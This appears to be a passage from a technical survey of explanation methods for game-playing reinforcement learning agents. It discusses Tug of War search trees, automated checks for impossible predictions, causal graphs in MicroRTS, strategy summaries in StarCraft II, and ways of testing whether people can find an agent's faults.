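| Agent bottom, enemy bottom | 0.95 or 0.85 | 0.90 or 0.70 | 0.85 |

Each cell has two numbers, one for each enemy reply. In the top row, attacking leaves the agent with 0.40 at worst and defending leaves it with 0.55 at worst, so the agent would defend, and the row's value is 0.55. The same steps give the other rows' values. A first purchase in the top lane is worth 0.55, the lower of its two rows' values, and one in the bottom lane is worth 0.45. The agent therefore buys in the top lane, even though the best final state in the tree follows a purchase in the bottom lane.

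Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a damaged base recovers, which raises the 0.35 in the third row to 0.75. The value of that row and the value of buying in the bottom lane both become 0.75, so one false prediction out of 16 changes the purchase. If the same error had instead raised the 0.95 in the last row to 1.00, nothing would have changed.

Weak play in Tug of War can come from the minimax search as well as from errors in the agent's learned parts, although Lam and colleagues write that an agent with perfect parts would play perfectly. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) explain in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* that minimax assumes the opponent sees the agent's purchase and then replies, but in the game neither player knows the other's purchase until both are final. The agent may therefore be too cautious. In the small tree, against an opponent who picks a lane at random,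 buying in the bottom lane would win 65% of the time on average and buying in the top lane 58.5%.

### A faithful explanation that is too big to read

The tree is a faithful explanation because the agent computes its choice from it, so nobody has to guess afterwards what the agent considered. The tree is also easier to check than a reward bar, because a person can compare a predicted detail, such as "this base will have 900 health", with the state before it.

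Checking every prediction in one tree would take almost nine hours at ten seconds each, and a game can have 40 trees. A tree omits every purchase that the ranker discarded, sometimes thousands, so a good option may be missing. It also doesn't show how the transition model arrived at a prediction.

The interface therefore shows little of the tree at first. The user pauses a replay at a decision point and sees a graph of the estimated chance of winning for each purchase at the root. When the user opens the tree, it shows a single path with the agent's best purchase, the enemy's best reply, and the same for the next step. The user can then widen the tree by adding the next-best purchase, or deepen it by following a purchase further ahead. An agent that doesn't search could offer only a list of purchases and their values, which Dodge and colleagues call a "search stump".

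Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues later redesigned the display in *Why did my AI agent lose?* Time runs left to right, each purchase has its own row, and most rows stay collapsed until the user opens them. Charts of the whole game help the user choose which decision to examine first.

Starting with the best path makes it easier to find errors that overrate a purchase than errors that underrate one. If a false prediction makes a bad purchase look good, the purchase moves up the list and the user soon sees it. A good purchase that is underrated moves down the list or disappears from the tree, where the user is less likely to notice the error.

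### What the developers found in lost games

Three of the system's main software developers and two of the agent's designers examined search trees together for about four hours over several sessions. They had the agent play many games against other agents from its training pool and collected 13 that it lost. Examining early decisions was unproductive because all the purchases had similar estimates. The team had more success with decisions just before a sudden drop in the estimated chance of winning, and with decisions where the estimates varied a lot.

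Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, call an error in the agent's reasoning a *fault* and the bad decision it may cause a *failure*. Lam and colleagues were looking for faults, and four of those they found contradict the rules of the game:

| Prediction in the tree | Why it is impossible | Suspected cause or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's bottom base, almost destroyed at decision 39, has more health at decision 40 | Bases never regain health | Too little training with badly damaged bases |
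| The enemy has two immortals in the bottom lane but no building that produces them | Every unit comes from a building | Too little experience of immortals in that lane |
| Two different pairs of purchases in the top lane lead to different numbers of marines in the bottom lane | Purchases in one lane don't affect the other | More training examples that show the lanes are independent |
| The agent's base falls at decision 26, but play goes on to decision 27 | The game ends when a base falls | The search doesn't stop when health is close to zero |

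The last of these can directly distort a choice. The state-value function gave the impossible state at decision 27 some chance of winning. That value passed back to the root, so a purchase that leads to defeat could rank above a better one. Lam and colleagues note that the fault may lie in the search procedure rather than the networks, since the procedure could have treated near-zero health as zero.

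Other faults break no rule but still look wrong. In one tree, two nearly identical sequences of purchases led to nearly identical states, but the agent predicted it would win by destroying the enemy's top base in one and the bottom base in the other. A single figure for the chance of winning might not have shown this difference, because both states could have the same total. Tabatabai and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which two purchases differed by one marine but had estimated chances of winning of 98.7% and 0.5%.

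Another example is a lost game in which the agent misjudged its opponent. At decision 11, the agent predicted that the enemy would buy one immortal in the bottom lane, but the enemy bought nine marines there. The agent made its next purchase in the top lane and went on to lose the bottom base. In the search tree for that purchase, most of the options had an estimated 98% or 99% chance of winning, including several in the bottom lane, so the agent seems to have badly underestimated the threat. The user who discovers these errors in the example is imaginary, but the game and the predictions came from the trained agent.

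The case study doesn't show that any particular fault lost a game. To test that, the team could have corrected a false prediction and run the search again. If the agent then chose a different purchase, they could have compared the two purchases by counterfactual replay. The team also examined only games the agent lost. If the trees from its wins contain just as many impossible predictions, these faults may have little to do with losing.

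### From one fault to a search for all of them

Most of these faults have a simple general description, such as "a base regains health", so a program can search for them. The team wrote a script that went through every state in every tree from six lost games. In four of the six, the agent, just before losing, had predicted that a base would regain health, sometimes by over 10%.

The error could appear just before most defeats without causing any of them. An agent about to lose usually has a badly damaged base, and the team suspected that the transition model was least reliable in those states.

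Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, turned the script into a general tool. It stores the predicted states and purchases in a database. The user writes a rule that describes something that should never or hardly ever happen, and the tool finds every match and highlights it in the tree. A rule can cover:

- **one state**, such as immortals on the field without a building that produces them
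- **a change between two states**, such as a base with more health afterwards than before
- **a symmetry**, such as the chances of winning in each lane, which should swap places if someone swaps the lanes

To check a symmetry, the tool has to alter the states and run the networks again, because the altered states are not in the original tree.

The developers tried the tool on one lost game with 29 decisions and 103,520 predicted changes from one state to the next:

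| Impossible prediction | Number found | Where in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy's top base regains health | 26,540 | Almost every decision after the first two |
| A base loses health before the other player has any buildings | 6,311 | First five decisions |
| Agent's top base regains health | 2,403 | Five decisions |
| Immortals without a building | 663 | Three decisions, with 611 cases at the last |
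| Banelings without a building | 2 | Decision 2 |

The developers suspect that immortals caused more trouble than banelings because the agent rarely buys them and so had less experience of them.

In about a quarter of the predicted changes, the enemy's top base regained health, even after the developers excluded trivial increases. Yet this agent won 80% to 90% of its games against various opponents that don't search. Most of the errors must either have had no effect on its purchases, as with the 0.95 in the small tree, or have led to mistakes that those opponents couldn't exploit. The number of errors is therefore a poor measure of how much they hurt the agent's play. A rule against any increase also flags a base whose health goes from 1,991 to 1,994, an error that is unlikely to matter.

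Seven graduate students who knew reinforcement learning but had never seen the game also tried the tool. After a 30-minute tutorial, they wrote 126 rules in the rest of a two-hour session. The researchers judged that 98 followed from the game's own rules and another 12 described things that should usually hold. The other 16 rested on a mistaken assumption and could flag correct predictions as errors.

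About two thirds of the usable rules were new rather than variations on examples the students had seen. The largest group, 26 rules, concerned wins or losses the agent should not have predicted. One student wrote that an agent whose top base has no health left should have no chance of winning in the top lane, and the agent broke this rule too. These results show that people who didn't build the agent can write useful checks, but nobody compared the students with people who used the tree alone.

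Researchers have tried similar checks on chess engines, which can calculate a search tree without having to predict the game's rules. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) uses facts that an amateur can verify. For example, mirroring a board without pawns or castling rights doesn't change who should win. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero violated all four of that study's checks. A later replication, which used deeper searches, positions from real games and different versions of Stockfish, found the engine much more consistent. If the same holds in Tug of War, some violations of symmetry may be partly due to the agent searching only two steps ahead.

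### Answering questions about a tree

Other researchers use language models to explain the results of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that spends more time on branches that have gone well so far and therefore grows very uneven trees. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate a user's question into formal logic, which a program can check against the tree. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) avoids the hand-written logic. Its system sorts the question into a category, decides whether the tree contains enough evidence to answer it, and extends the search if it doesn't. *M2-PALE* (2026) extracts common patterns from the searches of agents that play a small version of checkers, then uses a language model to explain them.

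These systems could spare a user from opening hundreds of branches, but they might not reveal errors in the predictions. If a Tug of War tree showed a base regaining health, which the game's rules don't allow, an accurate summary of the tree would repeat the mistake unless the system also checked the prediction against the rules.

### When the people built the agent, or can't read its states

The five people in the case study had made the game, the networks and the interface, so they could recognise an impossible state at once and guess which network was responsible. Lam and colleagues argue that such experts will probably be the first to use these tools, so it makes sense to start with them. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the faults they would have found with only the replay, or with a few test scripts and no display. Khanna and colleagues later ran a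 controlled experiment with outside participants.

XAITK's *After Action Review for AI (AARfAI)*, the tool's public description, states that the interface is also specific to one game. A new game would need its own pictures of states and purchases, and its own rules to check.

Many planning agents are harder to explain because a person can't read their predictions. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, searches over *latent states*, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network develops during training. A rule about base health can't be applied to these lists because they have no entry for base health. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained versions of MuZero that could also turn latent states back into pictures of the game. They found that MuZero's predictions became less accurate the further ahead it looked, but that planning could correct for the errors.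 The latent states were better in the board games they tested than in the Atari games.

Searching for the highest predicted value doesn't always correct a model's errors, and may find a plan that only looks good because of one. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) reports that longer searches with released latent models sometimes ended in such plans, on up to half of the problems that one search method had already solved. The paper proposes an automatic check that doesn't require readable states. A second network infers the actions between consecutive predicted states, and the search gives the plan a worse score if these don't match the plan's own actions. The check improved two search methods on three models and added at most 3.1% to planning time.

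In Tug of War, a check like this might catch a predicted state that doesn't fit the purchases before it. But if the purchases were easy to recognise, it could miss a base that regains health. A one-line rule about base health would catch that error every time.

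## Explaining strategy across whole games

Someone who reads every search tree from a Tug of War match still has to work out whether the agent usually saves early or relies too much on one kind of unit. Some researchers try to answer such questions with a *causal graph*, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities are estimated to influence others. Other researchers summarize many recorded matches in short descriptions of what the agent tends to do.

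### Causal graphs drawn by experts

People often explain an event by giving its causes and comparing it with something that didn't happen. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) built explanations of this kind for an agent that plays a simplified one-on-one version of StarCraft II. The agent has four actions, and nine quantities describe the state, including the numbers of workers, supply depots (which allow a bigger army), barracks and combat units.

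Their *action influence model* is a causal graph in which every arrow is tied to a specific action. For example, depots and barracks affect the number of combat units only when the agent takes the action that trains those units. An expert draws the arrows by hand, and the program learns the size of each influence while the agent trains. Whenever the agent builds a depot, the program updates only the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers.

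To explain why the agent built a depot, the program follows the arrows from that action to the rewards. More depots allow more combat units, which destroy more enemy units and buildings. If the chain is long, the explanation keeps only its first and last links.

To answer a "why not" question, the program compares the current situation with one in which the other action would have been better. In the paper's example, the agent has 12 workers, one depot, two barracks and 22 combat units. It builds a depot, and the user asks why it didn't build a barracks. The program works out that a barracks would have been the better choice if the agent had three depots and everything else were the same. It then drops everything the two cases share and fills in a template to explain that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units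 and buildings.

This answer leaves out the most useful detail, the number three. A user who learned that the agent builds three depots before another barracks could check that in the next match. The stated goal doesn't help much, because depots and barracks lead to the same goals in the graph. That goal also comes from the expert's graph. The agent learned its policy without such a graph, so it may choose depots for some other reason.

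Madumal and colleagues first tested whether the equations could predict the agent's actions in six environments. For each state, the program's guess was the action with the largest predicted effect. This rule would fail for an agent that often makes small preparatory moves. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, calls the accuracy reasonable and the extra training time negligible.

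They then ran a study in which 120 people watched agents play StarCraft II. Each person received one type of explanation, from the causal model or one of two simpler methods used for comparison. Participants predicted what the agent would do, rated the explanations and rated their trust in the agent. Those given causal explanations predicted the agent's actions significantly better and were significantly more satisfied with the explanations. The paper's abstract also claims an improvement in trust, but according to its introduction, this difference was not statistically significant.

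This is a clearer result for prediction than reward bars and saliency maps produced in the fort game with about as many participants. But part of the benefit may come from the expert's knowledge of StarCraft. A participant who learns that depots allow a bigger army can better predict any competent player, so the result doesn't show how much people learned about this agent.

### Learning the arrows from recorded play

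Hand-drawn graphs require an expert for every game, and the expert can be wrong. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) learns the arrows from data instead. It also uses the same model to train the agent and to produce the explanations, which should make the explanations more faithful.

Zhang and colleagues see two problems with using these methods in RTS games. The statistical tests that find the arrows become very slow as the number of quantities grows. Attaching arrows to actions also produces obvious results, because each type of unit can do only a few things. For example, an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base adds little to what a viewer can already see.

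Their own method, CausalXRL, uses arrows between quantities and doesn't attach them to actions. For MicroRTS, it works as follows:

1. Replay many matches and count each side's units and buildings by type. Add a new entry to the record only when a count changes.
2. Calculate how much each count changes between one entry and the next. Put the counts themselves on a common scale, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.
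3. Take an ordered pair of counts, such as barracks and ranged units. Fit a model that predicts the change in ranged units from the current number of barracks and all the other counts. Do the same for every other pair.
4. Use the model to predict the change with barracks at 1 on the common scale, then at 0, with everything else the same. The difference is the estimated effect of barracks on ranged units.
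5. Produce many such estimates, and draw an arrow only if the central 95% of them are all above zero or all below it.

The models are sums of many small *regression trees*. Each tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the player has more than two workers, and assigns a number to each resulting group. The fitting procedure gives a range of plausible estimates for each effect. If the central 95% of the estimates run from −1.2 to −0.4, the method draws a negative arrow, but if they run from −0.9 to 0.1, it draws none because the range includes zero.

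A *global graph* covers all the recorded matches. A *local graph* reuses the same models but sets the other counts to their values in one state, and labels each arrow with the size of the effect in that state.

An expert still has to choose the quantities. Zhang and colleagues suggest that several experts propose them separately, use replay clips to debate any disagreements, and then vote.

### Barracks, ranged units and heavy units

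In one of the paper's examples, the agent plays blue and one of its workers is building a barracks. The red opponent already has a barracks and is producing a heavy unit. The local graph for this state has these arrows:

- from blue barracks to blue ranged units (positive)
- from blue ranged units to red heavy units (negative)
- from blue heavy units to red heavy units (negative)
- between blue ranged and blue heavy units, in both directions (negative)

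Zhang and colleagues interpret the last pair as a trade-off, since the agent can't spend the same resources on both types of unit. The arrow from ranged units is stronger, at −0.88 compared with −0.55. They conclude that the chain from barracks through ranged units to red heavy units is a promising way to weaken red. Later in the match, a ranged unit from the new barracks killed a red heavy unit. The researchers also simulated a version in which the agent produced more heavy units, and one of those killed a red heavy unit too.

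A single kill in each version is weak evidence about an average effect, and it doesn't show which unit is the better choice. Counterfactual replay could be used to compare the two units.

An arrow can also have several explanations. Ranged units might reduce the number of red heavy units by killing them or by prompting the opponent's program to build something else. The opponent in these matches was CoacAI, and the arrow might disappear against another program. The arrow from barracks to ranged units depends partly on the rules, which require a barracks, and partly on the agent's preference for ranged units over the alternatives, but the graph doesn't separate these two influences.

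### What the arrows assume

The estimates are causal only if the record includes everything that affects both quantities in a pair. Zhang and colleagues assume that it does. For example, a player who has saved many resources can build several ranged units now and several heavy units a moment later. If the record leaves out saved resources, the method might draw a positive arrow from ranged to heavy units, although the savings caused both.

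They did guard against one such problem by including the time elapsed in the match. Some units tend to appear together late in a game, and without the elapsed time, the method could wrongly identify this as an influence.

The 95% cut-off also affects which arrows appear. Zhang and colleagues drew one global graph with three cut-offs, and raising the cut-off from 95% to 99% removed three arrows. Two of these were the pair between blue ranged and blue heavy units that they had interpreted as a trade-off, so that pair is among the less certain arrows.

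Moving from 90% to 95% removed five arrows, including those from blue bases to blue workers and from red barracks to red heavy units. But both influences exist, because the rules require these buildings to produce those units. The trees may have had too little to learn from, for example because a player usually has one base all game. A missing arrow is therefore poor evidence that one quantity doesn't affect another.

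Some arrows may also be false. The 14 quantities form 14 × 13 = 182 ordered pairs, so if each range behaved like an ordinary 95% interval and no influence were real, about nine arrows would still appear by chance.

Zhang and colleagues state that the graphs describe the policy's behaviour in the recorded matches and do not recover the network's internal computations. Even a correct graph therefore wouldn't show how the agent makes its choices. In this respect, the graphs are less faithful than the Tug of War search tree.

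### How well CausalXRL predicts actions

To check the graphs against the agents' behaviour, Zhang and colleagues added the agent's action as another quantity and predicted it from the quantities with arrows pointing to it. They compared these predictions with those of a linear model and a decision tree that could use the whole state.

| Environment | Quantities | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
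|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel (two-player Pong) | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

CausalXRL did worse than the decision tree on CartPole but did best in the other three environments, with its largest lead in MicroRTS-Lite. It also built the MicroRTS-Lite graph in half a second, while two established methods took 7.4 and 20.9 seconds.

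We can't tell from these figures whether the arrows in the barracks example are right. The tests used graphs of the original state features and the agent's actions, while the example's graph connects unit counts and includes no action. Arrows also don't have to be causal to give good predictions, since a quantity can predict an action without influencing it. The researchers also removed every case in which the local graph had no arrow pointing to the action, so the figures leave out cases the method couldn't explain.

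### The study with eight experienced players

Zhang and colleagues recruited eight people through a graduate student email list. All had played RTS games for more than seven years, averaging over 1,000 hours of play. After learning the rules of MicroRTS and some basics of causality, they watched a clip, wrote down the influences they noticed and compared their lists with the global graph.

The participants then answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen a few steps after a given state. Each answered different questions with and without the local graph. All eight answers with the graph were correct, compared with four of the eight without it.

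Only participants without the causal graph could look back at earlier states and inspect SHAP values, which show how much each input contributed to a prediction. The difference in results might therefore have arisen partly because the SHAP values or earlier states distracted people, and not only because of the causal graph.

Eight answers is also a very small sample. If each person answered one question per condition, four people were right only with the graph and nobody was right only without it. If the tools made no difference, four such cases would all favor the same condition one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence exploratory and say they didn't design the study for statistical comparisons.

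The questions may also have favoured the graph. One question described a game state and asked which type of blue unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. A participant could answer by following an arrow from red heavy units, without understanding why the agent acts as it does. Reward bars may have had a similar advantage in the fort-game study.

Participants liked the graphs, rating the local graph 4.63 out of 5 for helping them understand the agents and 4.00 for letting them anticipate an agent's next moves. The global graph scored 3.75 for including enough information, and one participant wanted it to show the direction of the effects. The same person read the two negative arrows between ranged and heavy units as a contradiction until the experimenter explained the trade-off. Even experienced players may therefore need help with these graphs.

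### Describing tactics in StarCraft II

Explanation tools can also describe an agent's habits without making claims about causes. In *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) looked for short rules that fit many recorded battles in StarCraft II.

In their game, an army starts at the bottom of the map and must destroy the enemy's command centre at the top. Any of the three lanes may be blocked. Two defended buildings stand halfway up the map, and capturing one can bring reinforcements. The most valuable is the starport, which provides aircraft that fly over obstacles and that no enemy unit can shoot down.

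The researchers recorded 1,000 battles by each of three agents. One was a neural agent, one followed six rules the researchers had written, and one acted at random. A program described each step by 51 features, such as whether the command centre has defenders or the ground units are advancing towards it.

The program then sorted each agent's battles into groups with similar play. For every battle, it calculated how often and how early each situation occurred, and which orders tended to follow which. This produced several thousand numbers per battle, and a clustering algorithm grouped battles with similar numbers. It found four groups for each agent, the rule-based one and the neural one.

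For each group, the program then filled in two templates with every possible combination of features:

- At some point condition C holds, and the agent then does A for most of the next d steps.
- The agent does A most of the time until goal G is reached.

"Most" can mean anything from 70% to 100%, because few agents follow a rule without exception.

A rule can fit every battle and still not describe a strategy, because an army that wanders about will also satisfy it. The researchers therefore compared each rule with the random agent's battles. If a rule holds in a share p of the agent's battles and a smaller share q of the random agent's, its score is

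p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

In one group of the rule-based agent's battles, the army always got close to the command centre at some point. The random agent's army did so in half of its battles, which gives a score of ln(1/0.5), or about 0.7. The rule-based agent also had aircraft at some point in every battle in the group. The random agent had them in only 5% of its battles, which gives a score of ln(1/0.05), or about 3, so having aircraft characterises the group much better.

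The best rules for that group describe a plan in which the agent obtains aircraft and sends them against the command centre while its ground units stand still. This plan matches the rules the researchers had written for the agent. The rules for another group describe a cautious habit of waiting when the command centre has defenders and there is no starport.

Checking a method on an agent whose strategy is known is a good idea, since nobody knows the correct description of a neural agent. But the researchers had used this agent's rules to help choose the 51 features, which made the rules easier to recover. The output also can't include a habit that involves something outside those features, such as how spread out the army is.

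The neural agent was harder to describe. It destroyed the command centre in 13% of its battles, compared with 52% for the rule-based agent and 4% for the random one. In one group of 158 battles, it had learned the same plan with the starport and aircraft. In the largest group, 535 of the 900 battles analysed, it usually tried to capture a building and then wandered around the middle of the map.

Sequeira and colleagues attribute the wandering to indecision because no rule captured it. That is possible, but the agent might also have been responding to something the features didn't cover.

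A rule can also score well even if it describes little of an agent's usual play. One of the rules listed for the rule-based agent holds in only 2% of the battles in its group, and made the list because the random agent almost never does the same. The researchers didn't test whether the descriptions help people understand or predict an agent.

### Shortening a team's list of orders

Wai, Geng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, shorten the list of orders itself. Their example is a SMAC battle between two teams of four tanks. They recorded 1,100 battles by a trained team and stored them in a second network that groups similar events and sequences. From this network, they extracted a typical order for each tank in every three-step interval. Another program merged the four tanks' orders into one where possible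 and removed repetitions.

Here is the second half of a winning battle before and after the merging. A number stands for the enemy that a tank attacks.

| Steps | Tank 1 | Tank 2 | Tank 3 | Tank 4 | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Attack 0 |
| 16–18 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Attack 3 |
| 19–21 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Attack 1 |
| 22–24 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Attack 1 |
| 25–27 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Attack 2 |
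| 28–30 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Move east | Attack 2 |

The summary clearly shows the main tactic, in which all four tanks attack one enemy at a time, in the order 0, 3, 1, 2. But it leaves out that the second tank kept attacking enemy 3 for longer, the third switched to enemy 2 early, and the fourth drove away at the end. These differences could be small mistakes or sensible reactions to the enemy's health.

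The summary also can't explain why the team chose this order, because it contains no information about the game state. Enemy 3 might have been the closest, the weakest or simply the one the team had learned to attack next. Wai and colleagues leave adding this information to future work.

*Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a longer game, in which four tanks must defeat the enemy and reach a target via eight points on the map. The method reduced 254 steps to 26 lines. Most of these lines contain only compass directions, so a reader would need the map to understand them.

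They also ran an online survey. Participants watched videos of five games from each of the two scenarios, with and without explanations, and answered six questions per game about clarity, usefulness and satisfaction. The paper reports 86.67% agreement for the simple battle and 83.33% for the longer game.

The paper doesn't give the number of participants or say what these percentages count. Six questions about each of five games make 30 items, and the percentages equal 26/30 and 25/30, so they may be the share of items with a high average rating rather than the share of people who agreed. Either way, the survey measured whether people liked the explanations, and participants didn't have to predict an order or find a mistake.

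### Grouping MicroRTS matches by play style

Both methods use a vocabulary that people chose in advance. In *Play Style Identification Using Low-Level Representations of Play Traces in MicroRTS*, Yu Xia, Gow and Lucas (2025) wanted to find play styles without one. They recorded matches between 13 programs on a 12×12 map with 12 starting arrangements, labelled A to L.

They trained an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress its input into a short list of numbers and rebuild the input from that list. To rebuild it well, the network has to keep the most informative patterns. Each input was a sequence of 32 moments when the player gave an order, including every cell of the map. The network compressed each sequence into 1,024 numbers, which a standard method reduced to 64. A clustering algorithm then grouped the sequences by similarity.

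The researchers knew which program had played each match, so they could check whether the groups matched the programs. They compared the results with a simpler method based on 18 hand-made statistics, mostly about how often a player used each type of order. On the scale below, 1 is a perfect match between groups and programs and 0 is what random grouping would achieve on average. These are the scores for 13 groups:

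| Information used | Arrangements A–K | Arrangement L |
|---|---|---|
| Map states only | 0.618 | 0.585 |
| Orders only | 0.660 | 0.668 |
| Map states and orders | 0.652 | 0.715 |
| 18 hand-made statistics | 0.597 | 0.620 |

Arrangement L is the stricter test, because the autoencoder's training data included none of its matches. The autoencoder did better than the statistics when its input included the orders, but its advantage shrinks with 16 groups, to 0.703 against 0.675 on arrangement L. Simple counts of orders therefore capture much of the difference between these programs.

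A program's name is also an imperfect label for its style, and some of the supposed mistakes were informative. The researchers built a tool that displays every sequence as a point and plays its video when the user selects it. They found that:

- MixedBot and Tiamat ended up in the same group, which makes sense because MixedBot sometimes uses Tiamat to choose its moves.
- Droplet's matches were split between a program that rushes with workers and one that searches ahead, and Droplet does both.
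- Several programs shared a group because an early attack by workers had beaten them before they could show a style of their own.
- Some programs that had crashed were grouped with one that never acts.

The most useful case involved mayari, one of the strongest programs. A few of its matches were grouped with those of programs that play at random. The videos showed that when mayari chose a certain worker to build its barracks, the other worker's path to the resources could be blocked, and that worker went back and forth. A person who sampled mayari's matches at random might easily have missed this.

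The method only identified the unusual matches, and the researchers had to watch them to find the cause. They also grouped the matches by opening sequence alone. Mayari recovered from its problem after that sequence, so the groups reflect how a program starts a game and may miss how it finishes.

### Finding where won and lost battles diverge

In *SAT-RTS*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) combine states, orders and results. They recorded about 404,000 states from 8,100 small battles in SMAC, with four or eight units per side.

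To compare two states, their program pairs each unit in one with a unit in the other so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. Suppose a player's two soldiers stand at positions 0 and 10 on a line in one state, and the game lists them at 9 and 1 in another. Pairing them in the listed order gives a distance of 9 + 9 = 18, but the best pairing gives 1 + 1 = 2, so the states count as almost the same. If one state has fewer units, the program adds imaginary ones very far away, so states with different numbers of units count as very different.

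The program then processes the states one at a time. If a new state is close enough to a stored example, it joins that example's group. Otherwise, it becomes the first example of a new group. The program sorts states by position first and then, within each group, by the units' health.

A separate program finds common sequences of orders, and written rules give them names such as "focus fire". The output includes maps of the groups, coloured by which side is ahead, and diagrams that connect tactics with results. A user can look for groups that occur in both won and lost battles, which Bai and colleagues call critical decision points.

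In one example, battles 109 and 179 both pass through group 21. In battle 109, the red side follows a defensive script, moves on to group 13 and loses. In battle 179, the red side's units all repeatedly fire at the nearest enemy, and it moves on to group 413 and wins. The later orders are the same in both battles, but by then the units' health already differs a lot. Bai and colleagues conclude that the defensive order was the main reason for the loss.

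That is a reasonable hypothesis, but two battles can't establish it. States in the same group are similar but not identical, so the winning side may already have had a small advantage, and StarCraft II battles involve some chance. Counterfactual replay would show how much the defensive script hurts the side using it.

The paper also charts every tactic used in each group of states, with its frequency and average result. This chart is better evidence because it covers many battles. For instance, units that attacked independently did well when their side clearly outnumbered the enemy, but they needed to coordinate against scattered enemies. A tactic could still look good because the agent mostly used it in the easier states within a group.

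Bai and colleagues tested the grouping more thoroughly than the explanations. They compared their distance measure with several others on artificial data with known groups. On the recorded battles, their method grouped states about as well as an established one and much faster, taking about 20 seconds for over 100,000 states. The main text includes no test of whether these tools help people understand an agent better.

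### What each method discards

All of these methods make long matches readable by leaving most of the record out.

| Method | Keeps | Discards |
|---|---|---|
| CausalXRL | Unit counts and how they change | Positions, health and individual orders |
| Sequeira and colleagues | Rules made from 51 features | Anything outside the features, and habits that random play shares |
| Wai and colleagues | The main order in each interval | The state, repetitions and what the minority of units did |
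| Yu Xia and colleagues | A list of numbers for each opening | The rest of the match, and any names for the patterns |
| Bai and colleagues | Groups of similar states and frequent orders | Rare orders and small differences within a group |

These methods could miss a known weakness of the MicroRTS agent of Huang and colleagues, which kept rebuilding its barracks against Droplet. CausalXRL would record the changing number of barracks, but its global graph cannot represent a repeated sequence. The rules of Sequeira and colleagues could describe the habit only if someone had already defined a feature for it. The method of Wai and colleagues could reduce several consecutive attempts to a single entry, which would look like ordinary construction.

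Yu Xia and colleagues' method might group these matches separately, but only if the problem began within the opening sequence. SAT-RTS couldn't detect it without changes, because its battles have no construction. A person watching one full replay would probably notice the problem, but would need to watch more replays to find out whether it recurred in other matches.

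## Testing whether people can find faults and rank agents

Someone who watches a MicroRTS agent keep rebuilding its barracks might describe the habit, predict the next attempt, report it as a fault, or trust the agent less. Researchers testing whether an explanation tool helps have to choose which of these responses to measure, and the result can depend on that choice.

### What to ask people

| What the person does | What it measures | How it can mislead |
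|---|---|---|
| Describes the agent | How much of its method they can put into words | Scorers may reward ideas that the explanation displays directly |
| Predicts its next action | Whether they can anticipate it | A wrong rule can give the right answer on an easy decision |
| Finds faults | Whether they can locate errors in its reasoning | Real errors that aren't on the researcher's list count as mistakes |
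| Accepts or rejects it | Whether they would rely on it | There may be no agreed right answer |
| Picks the better of two agents | Whether they can tell them apart | Half of all guesses are right |
| Ranks several agents | How finely they can tell them apart | Counting wins may be enough, without any understanding |
| Rates their trust or satisfaction | How they feel about the agent or the tool | They can be content and wrong |

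Prediction works badly in games with many options. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) point out in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* that the chance of naming the exact action almost disappears as the number of options grows. A researcher can give partial credit for close guesses, but then has to decide what counts as close. If the agent buys four marines, it isn't obvious whether "three marines" is a better prediction than "four marines and a baneling".

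Ranking avoids this problem and gives more information than a choice between two agents. There are 720 ways to order six agents, so a perfect ranking is unlikely to be luck. A researcher can also measure how far an imperfect ranking is from the correct one.

Ratings of trust and satisfaction are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A person could find a search tree clear, believe its overconfident estimates and rate it highly, yet still be wrong about the game. Trust is useful only if people trust the agent more when it is right than when it is wrong, and a satisfaction score can't measure that difference.

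People can also feel certain about things an explanation didn't show. In a Tug of War study by Dodge and colleagues, several participants seemed sure they knew the agent's long-term plan, such as destroying the enemy's bottom base. But the agent looked only two decisions ahead, so its search tree couldn't have shown a longer plan, and the agent may not have had one.

### The seven steps of After-Action Review for AI

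The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to debrief soldiers after training. A leader asks what was supposed to happen, what happened, why, and how to do better. Medical teams and fire services have adopted versions of it. Dodge and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate benefit on average, but those studies covered reviews of people's performance, not an AI's.

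Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020) adapted the method into After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI) in *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*. In AAR/AI, one person assesses an agent with a facilitator's help, whereas in the original method a team discusses its own performance. The assessor and facilitator repeat steps 3 to 6 for each decision.

The steps below are for the purchase the Tug of War agent made just after its opponent unexpectedly bought nine marines in the bottom lane. The answers in steps 3 to 6 come from the imaginary user in Tabatabai and colleagues' example.

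1. Define the rules. The facilitator explains the game, the display and how the review will work.
2. Explain the agent's objectives. The facilitator explains how a player wins.
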